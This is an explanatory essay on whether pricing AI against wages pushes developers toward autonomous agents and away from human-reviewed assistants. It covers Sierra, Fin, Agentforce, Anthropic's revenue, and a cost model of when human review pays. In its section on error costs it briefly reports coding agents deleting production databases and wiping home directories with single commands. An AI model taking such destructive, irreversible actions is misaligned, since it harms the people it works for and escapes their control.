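# Does Pricing AI Against Wages Push Developers Toward Autonomy Over Assistance?

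## What does it mean to price AI against wages?

Wage-benchmarked pricing means sizing the market for an AI product, or setting its price, by what it costs to pay people for the same work. Software companies have usually used other software as their benchmark, but now that AI systems can write code, answer customers and draft contracts, some of the companies that sell them have begun to use payroll, which is a much larger sum. Julien Bek of the venture capital firm Sequoia gives an example in a March 2026 essay, Sequoia's *Services*. A company might pay $10,000 a year for QuickBooks, an accounting program, and $120,000 for the accountant who closes its books. A vendor that closes the books itself can bid for the $120,000 instead of competing for the $10,000 with a better accounting program.

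The concern is that the bigger sum pulls developers away from tools that help an accountant and toward agents that do the accounting alone, leaving fewer people to notice when an agent makes a mistake. This is plausible, but "pricing AI against wages" can refer to three separate practices, which give developers different incentives.

### Sizing a market, setting a price, charging for a task

A company's total addressable market is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, relayed a report that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. The figure was reportedly based on all the work that AI models could complete, rather than on what businesses now spend on software. Bek does the same for one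 profession at a time, counting everything employers spend on labour in the field, in-house and outsourced, as the market for a vendor of finished work. Sizing a market by wages in this way produces a figure for investors, which a company can publish without changing what it charges customers.

At least one company actually charges customers a price set as a discount on a wage. Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, charges $5 for each support ticket its software resolves, against a benchmark of $20 for a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), a summary of an interview. Because the product is sold by comparison with a person, $5 looks cheap even if the computing costs far less.

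Charging per finished task determines when the vendor is paid, which is only once the work is complete. It leaves the size of the fee open. The vendor might base it on a wage, on its computing costs plus a margin, or on a competitor's price.

Sierra's price combines the wage comparison with the per-task fee, which may be why people treat them as the same thing. Other companies keep them separate. Anthropic describes its market as the world's work but bills developers by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. A law firm whose agent drafts a merger agreement and a student whose agent writes party invitations pay the same rate. Anthropic also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents it hosts, but this fee isn't tied to wages either.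 In the worked example in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a one-hour coding session comes to about 70 cents, including tokens.

A price can also resemble a salary without depending on results. The consultancy BCG repeats a rumour that OpenAI would offer a research agent at $20,000 a month, which the customer would owe whether or not the agent finished anything.

The mismatch between Anthropic's market and how it bills may not last. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst argues that the company needs charges customers can track, because some have run up unexpected bills. He predicts a move from charging for usage to charging per completed task. That would change what customers are billed for, but it would not by itself tie the price to anyone's wage.

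### What appears on the invoice

Most AI products use one of three charging units, or a mixture of them.

Under seat pricing, the customer pays a fixed fee for each person who uses the software. Microsoft, for example, lists its Copilot Business add-on at a regular price of $21 per user per month. The vendor's revenue therefore depends on how many people its customers employ to use the product.

Usage pricing charges for computing consumed, which vendors count in tokens, credits or actions. Anthropic, for example, charges by the token. According to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant by the seat but meters its autonomous agents in credits, at 25 credits per trigger. Usage pricing need not penalise human checking. Anthropic's hourly charge stops while an agent waits for a person to confirm an action, although the customer still pays that person's salary.

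Outcome pricing charges a fee for each finished piece of work, so someone has to define what counts as finished. Fin, the customer service company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per outcome. According to Stripe, the payments company that handles the billing, a request counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer solved the problem or doesn't ask for more help after receiving it. As the agent took on harder problems, a simple yes or no was no longer adequate, and Intercom widened its definition of success. BCG reports that payment per completed job remains among the least popular models for pricing agents, mainly because vendors and buyers struggle to agree on what a completed job is.

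Mixed pricing is common. Fin sells its agent with a helpdesk program that costs $29 per seat per month, so one bill can include a per-seat charge for human staff and a per-outcome charge for the agent.

### From assistant to autonomous agent

None of these units determines how much the software does alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent can still ask permission before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. This distinction matters for pricing because prices could do little to encourage or discourage autonomy if it simply came with capability.

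Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant to show that the levels are a matter of design. At every level, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- As an *operator*, the user does the searching and reading, and the agent suggests queries or summarises a report on demand.
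- A *collaborator* splits the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- A *consultant* comments on work that the agent plans and carries out.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An *observer* receives a finished report, and has activity logs to watch and an emergency off-switch.

Graded scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and to the car industry's levels of self-driving. For questions about pricing, three points on the scale matter most, and it helps to ask who starts the task, who checks it and who is responsible for the result.

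| | Who starts the work | Who checks it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A person, step by step | The same person, while using it | That person |
| Human in the loop | A person or an automatic trigger | A person, before the result takes effect | Usually the person who approved it, or their employer |
| Autonomous agent | A person, once, or an automatic trigger | Nobody beforehand; perhaps someone later, from logs or samples | Vendor or customer, as contract and law decide |

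An assistant sits at the operator end, where Feng and colleagues also place the common product label "copilot". Bek likewise describes the professional as using the tool and taking responsibility for the output. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review or approve the AI's work before it takes effect. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes such a level, at which the system cannot complete any task without human confirmation, and labels its highest level "human-out-of-the-loop". An autonomous agent completes a task without a person approving the steps.

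The boundary between the last two arrangements is blurry at the approver level. An approver who sees one action in fifty is in the loop only for that action. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will disengage and rubber-stamp requests, leaving a human in the loop who checks very little. And because the "user" on their scale may be another AI agent, a low level does not guarantee that any person is involved.

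Labels are an unreliable guide to where a product falls between assistance and autonomy. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, and "consultant" means nearly opposite things in two of them. In one, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a human calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the agent leads. Anthropic's stock market filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, calls the company's agents "Virtual Collaborators" that "work alongside humans". The same filing describes its office agent as "autonomously reading files" and carrying out multi-step workflows. Anthropic has begun merging that agent with its chat application, so a single product can occupy several points on the scale as a user goes from a quick question to a delegated project in one conversation.

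The industry's favourite terms, "copilot" and "autopilot", can mislead in a similar way. "A copilot sells the tool," Bek writes. "An autopilot sells the work." His distinction is about what the customer buys. One of his examples is Crosby, which sells confidentiality agreements directly to the companies that need them, bypassing the outside lawyers who would otherwise draft them. A vendor of this kind could employ lawyers to read every draft before it goes out, and the product would look the same to the buyer. Selling finished work may give a vendor a reason to remove the human reviewer, but it doesn't prove that the vendor has done so.

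### Automation and augmentation

Economists distinguish between automation, in which machines take over tasks that people did, and augmentation, in which technology makes people better at their tasks or gives them new ones. Autonomous agents roughly correspond to automation, and assistants to augmentation. The match is inexact because the scale of autonomy describes how a product works, while the economists' terms describe how it affects people's work.

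Take a support team of ten, each of whom closes 40 tickets a day. An assistant that drafts replies raises that to 50. Each worker still reads every reply and answers for it, so this is augmentation in the plainest sense. But if customers keep sending 400 tickets a day, eight people can now handle them, and the employer may let two go. If faster support attracts more customers, all ten may stay. The design of the assistant is identical in both cases, and demand settles the outcome. (The vendor has a stake in it as well. At $21 a seat, the smaller team is worth $42 a month less, and 40% of the software buyers that BCG surveyed named cutting seats as their main way to reduce spending.)

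The mismatch also appears at the other end of the scale. Bek writes that most large companies negotiate seriously with only their top 20% of suppliers, because paying people to negotiate with the rest isn't worthwhile. A highly autonomous agent could handle those neglected contracts from start to finish without anyone approving its steps, but it wouldn't take over anyone's task, because no employer was paying for the work. Bek calls this "abandoned work". BCG gives the milder case of accounting software that helps a firm close its books weekly or daily instead of monthly.

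Wages are an awkward benchmark for work that companies have left undone. One can calculate the cost of hiring people to negotiate with every small supplier, but companies have not done this because it was not worth that much to them. A market estimate that values such work at human wages will be too high, and a vendor selling it will have to base its price on the savings the work produces.

### The claim as a chain

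The argument that wage benchmarks push developers toward autonomy consists of four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Companies sell AI against payroll.** A large number in a prospectus is weak support for this. The wage has to enter the price, or at least the budget from which the customer pays.
2. **Autonomy then earns more.** For the same task, a vendor has to keep more money from an agent that finishes alone than from an assistant or from an agent whose work a person reviews, once someone has paid for the reviewing and for the mistakes. Buyers also have to want it, and 91% of those in BCG's survey were interested only in partially autonomous agents.
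3. **Developers build it for that reason.** Companies might price against wages and build autonomous agents at the same time without the price being the cause. Feng and colleagues suggest another influence, which is that the standard tests for agents mostly score how accurately they complete tasks alone.
4. **Human oversight and alignment work change as a result.** Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The direction of the change is not obvious in advance. A vendor of finished work saves money on every check it drops, yet if it also bears the cost of failures, it has a reason to pay for agents that people can trust unsupervised.

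## How much of today's AI is sold against payroll?

In late 2026, AI companies use wages far more often to describe their markets than to set their prices. They claim markets worth tens of trillions of dollars, on the scale of the world's wage bill, but mostly charge by token or by user. Pricing against the cost of a worker appears mainly in customer service and brings in a very small share of the industry's revenue.

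### Markets the size of the wage bill

Mechanize, a startup launched in 2025 to automate all work, sized its market by adding up wages. It counted $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide. But its own income comes from selling training material to AI developers, in the form of simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks.

Anthropic's reported $30 trillion is about half of Mechanize's worldwide figure. The number came from people familiar with the company's plans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, Anthropic had not published it by late August, and it could still change. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan the reasoning is that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is the labour market for code. He added that other companies are building cheaper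 models for particular industries on open-source systems, which could limit how much of that market Anthropic captures.

A more basic problem with counting wages as a market is that AI vendors could collect $30 trillion only if customers paid as much for the software as they had paid people, and then few customers would have a reason to switch. Sierra's $5 ticket costs a quarter as much as a $20 human one. If every vendor charged that fraction of the human cost, the same work would bring in roughly $7.5 trillion. Competition between vendors would push that lower.

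Investors have seen inflated estimates of market size before. In 2019, Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the mileage of every private car and public transport service worldwide. In May 2026, SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion came from AI. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, judged the AI portion to be at the edge of what was plausible, if not past it. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's number nonsense because it nearly equals US GDP. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's number as a mission statement and build their own forecasts, but he thinks small investors may take it literally.

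A mission statement can still affect what a company does. According to The Next Web, a large market estimate can be used to guide product priorities and justify spending on data centres. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* points out that this warning was also a sales pitch. Talk of replacing workers also moves share prices. Over the next month, speculation that Anthropic's coding tools could replace office workers unsettled the shares of software companies, and then those of professional services firms.

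### Anthropic's revenue beside its market

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file to sell shares to the American public, is dated October 26. The company amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. These filings give an unusually detailed view of what an AI developer earns.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The company projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The table compares these amounts with the reported market and with two measures of the existing technology business. One is the revenue of the 191 technology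 companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. The other is a figure for spending on business software that the analyst Ben Bajarin gave in response to the filing, reported by Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

| | Yearly amount | Share of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.02% |
| Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.2% |
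| Anthropic's projection for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 0.6–0.7% |
| Business software spending outside China | almost $1.5 trillion | 5% |
| Revenue of 191 listed US technology companies | $2.4 trillion | 8% |

A small share of a large market is normal for a young company, so the table doesn't refute the $30 trillion figure. How Anthropic earns its revenue is more informative. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, divides the company's $33.2 billion of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 into $26.3 billion from consumption (79%) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%). Team subscriptions cost $20 to $125 per user per month, depending on the seat type and how the customer pays. Large organisations can pay from $20 per seat and buy usage separately at the same token rates as developers.

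None of these prices is based on wages, and they have fallen while wages have not. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, a 20% cut. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts across its models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which Nolan reads as a possible sign of pressure from cheaper competitors. A vendor that priced at a fixed discount to wages would have had no reason to make those cuts.

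AI might still be sold against payroll in a looser sense, if customers paid for it with money set aside for staff. The filing's evidence on this is indirect. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sacra notes that cloud platforms let companies buy Claude through purchasing arrangements they already have. That suggests much of the money comes from technology budgets, although a finance department can cut hiring to pay for computing.

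The amounts are also small for the customers. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to Fried. That is less than the $120,000 accountant in Bek's example. Those customers spent under 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Some of the revenue also has little to do with anyone's job. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of it came from customers who broke its rules, and outside experts suspect that many of them were querying Claude in bulk to train their own models.

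Many customers pay by usage without multiyear contracts, so they haven't committed to the spending the way an employer commits to a payroll. Reuters found that this is true of many large clients too. Morningstar's analyst describes the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, and expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions eventually.

### Can the investment pay off without replacing workers?

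Some people think AI companies will eventually have to draw revenue from the money employers spend on wages, whatever they charge for today. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told Bloomberg in late 2025 that he did not believe the industry's investment could pay off without destroying jobs, because companies would have to replace human labour to make money.

Anthropic's spending commitments lend his argument some support. Sacra puts them at about $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's annualized October revenue, which Sacra estimates at $80 billion. Anthropic has to grow a great deal to meet those commitments, and payroll is the largest pool of money its customers have.

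But growth on this scale would not have to come out of wages. If Anthropic's revenue reached $200 billion in 2028, it would equal about 13% of what businesses outside China now spend on software. Traditional business software, as Nolan notes, made workers more productive and rarely replaced them outright, yet it became an enormous industry. Customers may also pay for work that nobody does today, such as negotiating with small suppliers. Anthropic already reports an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, which excludes pay in shares and charitable donations. With those costs included, it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

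One company could plausibly take an eighth of the world's software spending, but it is less plausible that OpenAI, Google and several others could each do so at once. Hinton's argument is therefore more persuasive about the industry as a whole than about any single developer. Even if he is right, developers need not build autonomous agents, because an assistant that drafts replies can also shrink a support team while people still read every message.

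### What the price lists count

Companies other than the large developers set prices closer to the cost of a worker. The table compares seven products. The prices for Zendesk, Agentforce and Devin are from 2025, and large customers often negotiate their own terms.

| Product | Fee | Nearest human equivalent | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, customer service | $5 per resolved ticket | A ticket that a person handles, at $20 | No fee |
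| Fin, customer service | $0.99 per outcome | A ticket that a person handles | No fee unless the case still counts as an outcome |
| Zendesk, customer service | $1.50 per automated resolution, if bought in advance (2025) | A ticket that a person handles | No fee |
| Salesforce Agentforce, business agents | $0.10 per action (2025) | A fragment of a task | The customer pays for the actions taken |
| Cognition's Devin, coding agent | $2.25 per computing unit (2025) | About 15 minutes of work | The customer pays for the computing used |
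| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, assistant | $21 per user per month | None; the fee comes on top of a salary | The fee is still due |
| Claude Fable 5.2, model for developers | $8 and $40 per million tokens read and written | None | The customer pays for the tokens used |

Only Sierra states a human cost alongside its fee. Fin and Zendesk also charge for each customer problem dealt with, so a buyer can easily compare their fees with the cost of a support worker. But their list prices are flat, so a company with a support centre in Manila pays Fin the same $0.99 as one with a centre in Zurich, where wages are several times higher. The highest of the three fees is also five times the lowest. Some of that gap probably reflects harder tickets or different definitions of a resolution, but one would expect the fees to be closer if they were based mainly on the cost of a human agent.

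Devin's price resembles a wage, but it is a charge for computing. Cognition calls the product an AI software engineer and bills for its work in units. Devin uses about four units an hour, which cost around $9, and that hourly figure invites comparison with an engineer's pay. The units measure computing, however, and the customer pays for them whether or not the code works.

### How Agentforce moved away from the conversation

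Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has tried all three ways of charging with a single product. It launched Agentforce in October 2024 at $2 per conversation. A conversation is roughly what a support worker handles, so this was the easiest of Salesforce's prices to compare with payroll. Unlike Sierra's fee, the $2 was due whether or not the agent solved the customer's problem.

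Charging for Agentforce by the conversation suited few jobs beyond customer service. A password reset cost as much as a long billing dispute, and an agent that updates records overnight holds no conversations. In May 2025 Salesforce introduced credits, which came to $0.10 per action. A task that took 20 actions cost the same as a conversation had, so simple requests became much cheaper and complicated ones could cost more. The change made Agentforce usable for more kinds of work but made the bill harder to predict, because a customer can't easily know how many actions an agent will need.

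Salesforce then added licences that cover an employee's use of agents for a fixed monthly fee. By the end of 2025 it was steering customers back toward paying per user, the standard way of selling office software, mainly because they wanted predictable bills. Salesforce markets the product as "digital labor", so its experience shows that a vendor can talk about replacing labour while its customers push it toward a price with no connection to wages. But this is only one company, and Fin has kept charging by outcome.

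### Three cents on the dollar

Ryan Stevens's study *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) is the source of a widely repeated claim that firms spend about three cents on AI for each dollar they stop spending on people. The study's finding is narrower than that claim. If the popular claim is right, vendors are collecting very little of the payroll they displace.

Stevens used payment records from an American expense-management platform, covering the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He tracked how much firms paid to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to the main providers of AI models. He grouped firms by the share of their spending that had gone to freelancers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and compared how the groups changed afterwards. The firms that had relied most on freelancers took up AI earlier and spent more on it, while their spending on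 freelancers fell. By the end of the period, the share of their spending that went to AI providers had risen by 0.8 percentage points relative to the firms that had relied on freelancers least. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar less spent on freelancers went with about three cents more spent on AI.

So the "people" in the popular version are online freelancers. Employees differ because their work is harder to hand over in pieces, and dismissing them takes longer and costs more. The ratio could also be too low or too high. It would be too low if some of the freelance work disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI or moved to the firm's own staff, as it may have. Stevens counted payments to model providers, so the ratio would also miss AI that firms bought inside other software. But some of the new AI spending surely went on things freelancers had never done, which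 would make the true cost of replacing them lower than three cents.

Three cents is a rough estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with widespread wage-benchmarked pricing. A vendor that charged Sierra's rate, a quarter of the human cost, would collect 25 cents for each dollar of work replaced. A firm that cut $10,000 of freelance work and spent another $300 on AI was probably paying for ordinary subscriptions and tokens, at prices that reflect computing costs and competition. At the same ratio, AI companies would collect $900 billion a year from the whole $30 trillion, which would be a very large business but smaller than today's market for business software.

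The low ratio also means that a modest amount of AI revenue can accompany large effects on work. Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their expenses on its products. At three cents on the dollar, if all of that spending had replaced labour, the displaced work would equal as much as 3% of their expenses. This is an extreme case, because much of what companies buy from Anthropic replaces nobody, but it shows why a vendor's revenue is a poor measure of how much human work its products replace.

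### The share of revenue that follows a wage

Probably around 1% of what customers pay for AI, or less, is priced against wages. AI companies do not publish this share, so the estimate is rough. Sierra, the clearest case of such pricing, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2025. Ten companies of that size, all pricing as Sierra does, would together earn $1 billion a year, a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its October pace. Sierra and its competitors have grown since then, but total spending on AI also includes revenue at OpenAI and Google, which have grown too.

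The freelance data suggest that more of the revenue comes from money that would otherwise have gone to workers, but nobody has measured how much across the economy. Most AI companies, then, make their case to investors partly by citing wages, but wages have little to do with what they charge.

This weakens the first claim in the chain but doesn't settle the question of autonomy, because a vendor can earn more from delegated work without pricing it against wages. An agent that reads a code repository, edits files and runs tests calls a model many times. Sacra points out that spending on Claude can grow with the number and length of such tasks even when the number of users stays the same.

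## Why would a wage benchmark favour autonomy?

An assistant saves part of a worker's time, so a customer should pay at most part of a wage for it. An agent that does the whole task alone could be worth the whole wage, minus the cost of its mistakes. A vendor that sets prices by comparison with wages therefore stands to earn more from the agent, provided its mistakes cost little. When mistakes are expensive, the vendor stands to earn more from an agent whose work a person checks. If vendors compete hard enough, wages may stop affecting the price at all.

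### Bek's case for selling finished work

The best-known version of the argument is Julien Bek's essay for Sequoia. He starts from a common fear among founders of AI companies that the next version of Claude will include their product as a feature. He argues that a company selling a tool competes with the model developers, while one selling finished work uses their models as an input, so every improvement in the models makes its service cheaper and faster to deliver.

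Selling finished work also gives a vendor access to more money, as in Bek's QuickBooks example. By his count, companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software.

Bek advises founders to begin with work that companies already outsource. A company that sends its contracts to an outside law firm has accepted that outsiders can do the work, has a budget for it and is used to buying a result. To use an AI company instead, it only has to change vendors, whereas replacing employees means reorganising a department. Bek also recommends starting with work that follows definite rules, however complicated. Medical billing, for instance, involves translating doctors' notes into about 70,000 standard codes. Once the startup has collected data on what good decisions look like, it can move on to in-house work that takes more judgement.

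Freelance work seems to be following this order. Ramp (2026), the expense-management company whose payment records Stevens used, points out that firms can let freelancers' contracts lapse without severance pay or an HR process. Freelancers also tend to be hired for well-defined tasks, such as designing a logo or fixing code.

Bek invests in companies of this kind. *Are services the new software?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Bek wanted to use his essay to highlight startups Sequoia had recently backed, and the essay closes by inviting founders to contact him. His financial interest may help explain why he says so little about what happens when the finished work contains mistakes, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

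In the interview, Bek also told Kahn that readers had misunderstood the word "autopilot". He meant it in the aviation sense, where a pilot still monitors the system and handles the hardest parts of the flight. His example was an insurance startup that sells ten times as much per human expert as a traditional broker, so it still needs experts, but far fewer for the same amount of work.

Selling finished work does shift the gain from cutting supervision to the seller, though. Bek's ideal startup charges $80 for a service that used to cost $100, and pays any human experts out of that $80.

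### What a $10 task is worth

To compare the products, suppose a company pays *w* in wages for each task. An assistant saves a share *s* of the worker's time. An agent does the whole task, but its rate of serious mistakes is *e* higher than the worker's, and each mistake costs *L*. A reviewer costs *r* per task and lowers *e* to *e′*.

The table uses illustrative figures: *w* = $10, *s* = 30%, *e* = 4%, *e′* = 1% and *r* = $2. It shows each product's value to the customer before subtracting the vendor's price. That value is also the most the vendor could charge.

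| Product | Value per task | If an error costs $50 | If an error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | *s* × *w* | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Unsupervised agent | *w* − *e* × *L* | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Reviewed agent | *w* − *r* − *e′* × *L* | $7.50 | $6.00 |

When an error costs $50, the unsupervised agent is worth more than twice as much as the assistant. Review would cost $2 per task and prevent $1.50 of expected losses, so it isn't worth buying. When an error costs $200, review prevents $6 of expected losses for the same $2, and the unsupervised agent becomes the least valuable of the three products.

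Review is worth its cost when (*e* − *e′*) × *L* is greater than *r*, which with these figures means that an error has to cost more than about $67. The reviewed agent then remains the best product until an error costs $500, when even a 1% error rate is expensive enough for the assistant to match it. This generously assumes that the person using the assistant catches its mistakes along the way. The model therefore favours agents over assistants across most of its range, but it favours *unsupervised* agents only when errors are cheap.

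*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the same rule for software that reads figures from financial documents, where the choice is whether to accept a reading or send it to a person. For the $50 error, the rule is to review any result that is less than 95% likely to be correct. For the $200 error, the cut-off rises to 98%, so no single cut-off is best for every kind of result. The example's agent is right 96% of the time, so its results need review for the $200 error but not for the $50 error.

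A vendor can also apply the rule case by case if its agent can identify which results are likely to be wrong. Say the agent flags a fifth of its tasks, and 16% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The average error rate is still 4%. Reviewing only the flagged tasks costs an average of $0.40 per task and reduces the overall error rate to 1%. If each error costs $50, the product is worth $9.10, more than either the unsupervised agent or one with a person checking every result. So the most profitable design may keep some human review even when checking every result isn't worth the cost.

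### How good is the reviewer, and how bad is the error?

Two of the model's inputs are especially hard to estimate. One is how many mistakes a reviewer catches. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked AI agents' work. With a standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. If review lowers the error rate from 4% to only 3%, an error has to cost more than $200 before review is worth paying for, three times the earlier threshold. Weak review therefore gives a vendor a good financial reason to drop it, which leaves the customer with an agent that is wrong 4% of the time.

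The average cost of an error is also hard to estimate, because rare disasters can raise it far above the cost of a typical error. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases or wiped home directories with single commands. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $50 each and the other costs $10,000. The average is about $150, well above the $67 threshold. A company that had seen only the ordinary errors would estimate the cost at $50 and skip the review.

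Errors can also spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an unreviewed action as doing more damage when the actions before it were also unreviewed. If the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the best policy is to review almost all of them, even though each review still costs more than the harm from a single action. The parameters are made up, as they are in the $10 example, but for agents that work through long chains of steps, treating each task as separate, as the $10 model does, will understate the value of checking early ones.

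### The reviewer is on the payroll too

The wage does not appear in the review threshold. A check is worth doing if it costs less than the errors it prevents, and neither cost changes when a vendor quotes its price as a discount on a salary. A higher wage does widen the gap between the agent and the assistant, because an agent saves the whole wage and an assistant saves only 30% of it.

But reviewers also earn wages. If checking a task takes a fifth as long as doing it, and the same kind of professional does both, then reviewing a $40 task costs $8, and an error has to cost more than about $267 to justify the review. Errors in better-paid work probably cost more too, so lawyers' work won't necessarily get less review than support tickets. Review is still most expensive in the professions whose payrolls are most attractive to vendors.

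Paying reviewers also reduces the saving a vendor can advertise. In the example, an unsupervised agent removes $10 of payroll and a reviewed one removes $8. A vendor that charged half of the payroll it removed would earn $5 for the first and $4 for the second. Those fees would be the same at either error cost, because payroll doesn't include losses from errors.

Here the wage benchmark can distort the choice, beyond the ordinary appeal of a more valuable product. When errors cost $200, the unsupervised agent is worth only $2 to the customer and the reviewed one $6. A customer who knew this would refuse to pay $5 for the unsupervised agent, but one who saw the payroll savings every month and took a year to discover the error rate might agree to it. So the distortion depends on customers underestimating errors, and its size depends on who bears the losses under the contract.

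The incentive is more direct when the vendor supplies the reviewer. If it sells a finished task for $5 and spends $1 on computing and $2 on review, it makes $2. Removing the reviewer doubles that profit to $4, at least until errors lead to refunds or lost customers.

### Savings that never become cash

In the model, $3 of saved time is worth $3 in cash, but an employer can rarely turn one into the other. A small company whose only accountant saves 30% of her time still pays her whole salary, so it benefits only if she uses the time for something valuable. A firm with ten such accountants could in principle let three go, but it would have to reorganise everyone's work first. The saving doesn't show up in the accounts until a whole post is cut.

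This gives companies a much stronger incentive to automate the last task in a job than the first. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a task that takes a $10 million investment to automate. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the company keeps paying that person. If the task is the only one left, automating it saves the company the entire wage.

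Indivisible jobs put assistants at the greatest disadvantage, but they also disadvantage agents that cover only part of a job. An agent that handles a fifth of an accountant's duties with complete independence doesn't remove her salary either. Customers will pay most for *coverage*, meaning software that takes over everything a post involves. Human checking is an obstacle if it requires keeping the post, but much less of one if a single reviewer can check the work of ten former posts. Outsourced work largely avoids the problem, because a company can buy 30% fewer hours from a law firm, which is another reason for startups to begin with outsourced work.

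A vendor that charges by the seat loses revenue when its product lets a customer cut staff. Intercom's head of pricing, quoted in Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026), gives the example of its Fin agent shrinking a support team from 1,000 people to 200. At Intercom's list price of $29 per seat, the company would lose $23,200 a month. If each of the 800 people who left had closed 40 tickets a day for 21 days a month, Fin would now be handling 672,000 tickets a month, which would bring in about $665,000 at $0.99 each. Large customers would negotiate a discount and Fin wouldn't resolve every ticket, but even a tenth of that sum would be almost three times the lost seat revenue.

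Activant, a venture capital firm that favours pricing against labour, concedes that the seat vendors ServiceNow, Atlassian and Workday are all growing their AI revenue with no sign of losing seats. Some vendors also have customers who would object to a switch to selling finished work. A company that sells an assistant to law firms can't start selling finished contracts to those firms' clients without competing against its own customers. Bek sees this as an opening for startups that have no such customers.

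### What each way of charging rewards

The same agent can be a good or bad product for its vendor depending on the charging unit.

| | The vendor earns more when | Effect on autonomy | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat pricing | More people use the product | Favours assistants, and agents that leave staff numbers alone | Saving on computing at the expense of quality |
| Usage pricing | The product consumes more computing | Favours long runs and many agents | Wordy answers and unnecessary steps |
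| Outcome pricing | The agent finishes more tasks at a lower cost | Favours finishing without a person | A loose definition of success |

Only outcome pricing gives the vendor a direct reason to avoid handing a case to a person. By the time its agent hands over a case, the vendor has already paid for the computing, and it usually collects nothing when an employee finishes the job. This incentive pushes more strongly toward autonomy than a wage comparison alone would, and it would apply equally to a fee of 10 cents or $5.

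Outcome pricing also has advantages for customers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that a provider paid by the token has a reason to produce wordy answers, while one that charges a fixed subscription has a reason to settle for lower quality. They cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to Anthropic's decisions to let the model choose how long to think and to set its default effort to a medium level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read this as a provider saving money in a way that hurt its users, though Anthropic was also aiming for faster responses. Paying for results would give the provider a reason to use more computing when the task needs it.

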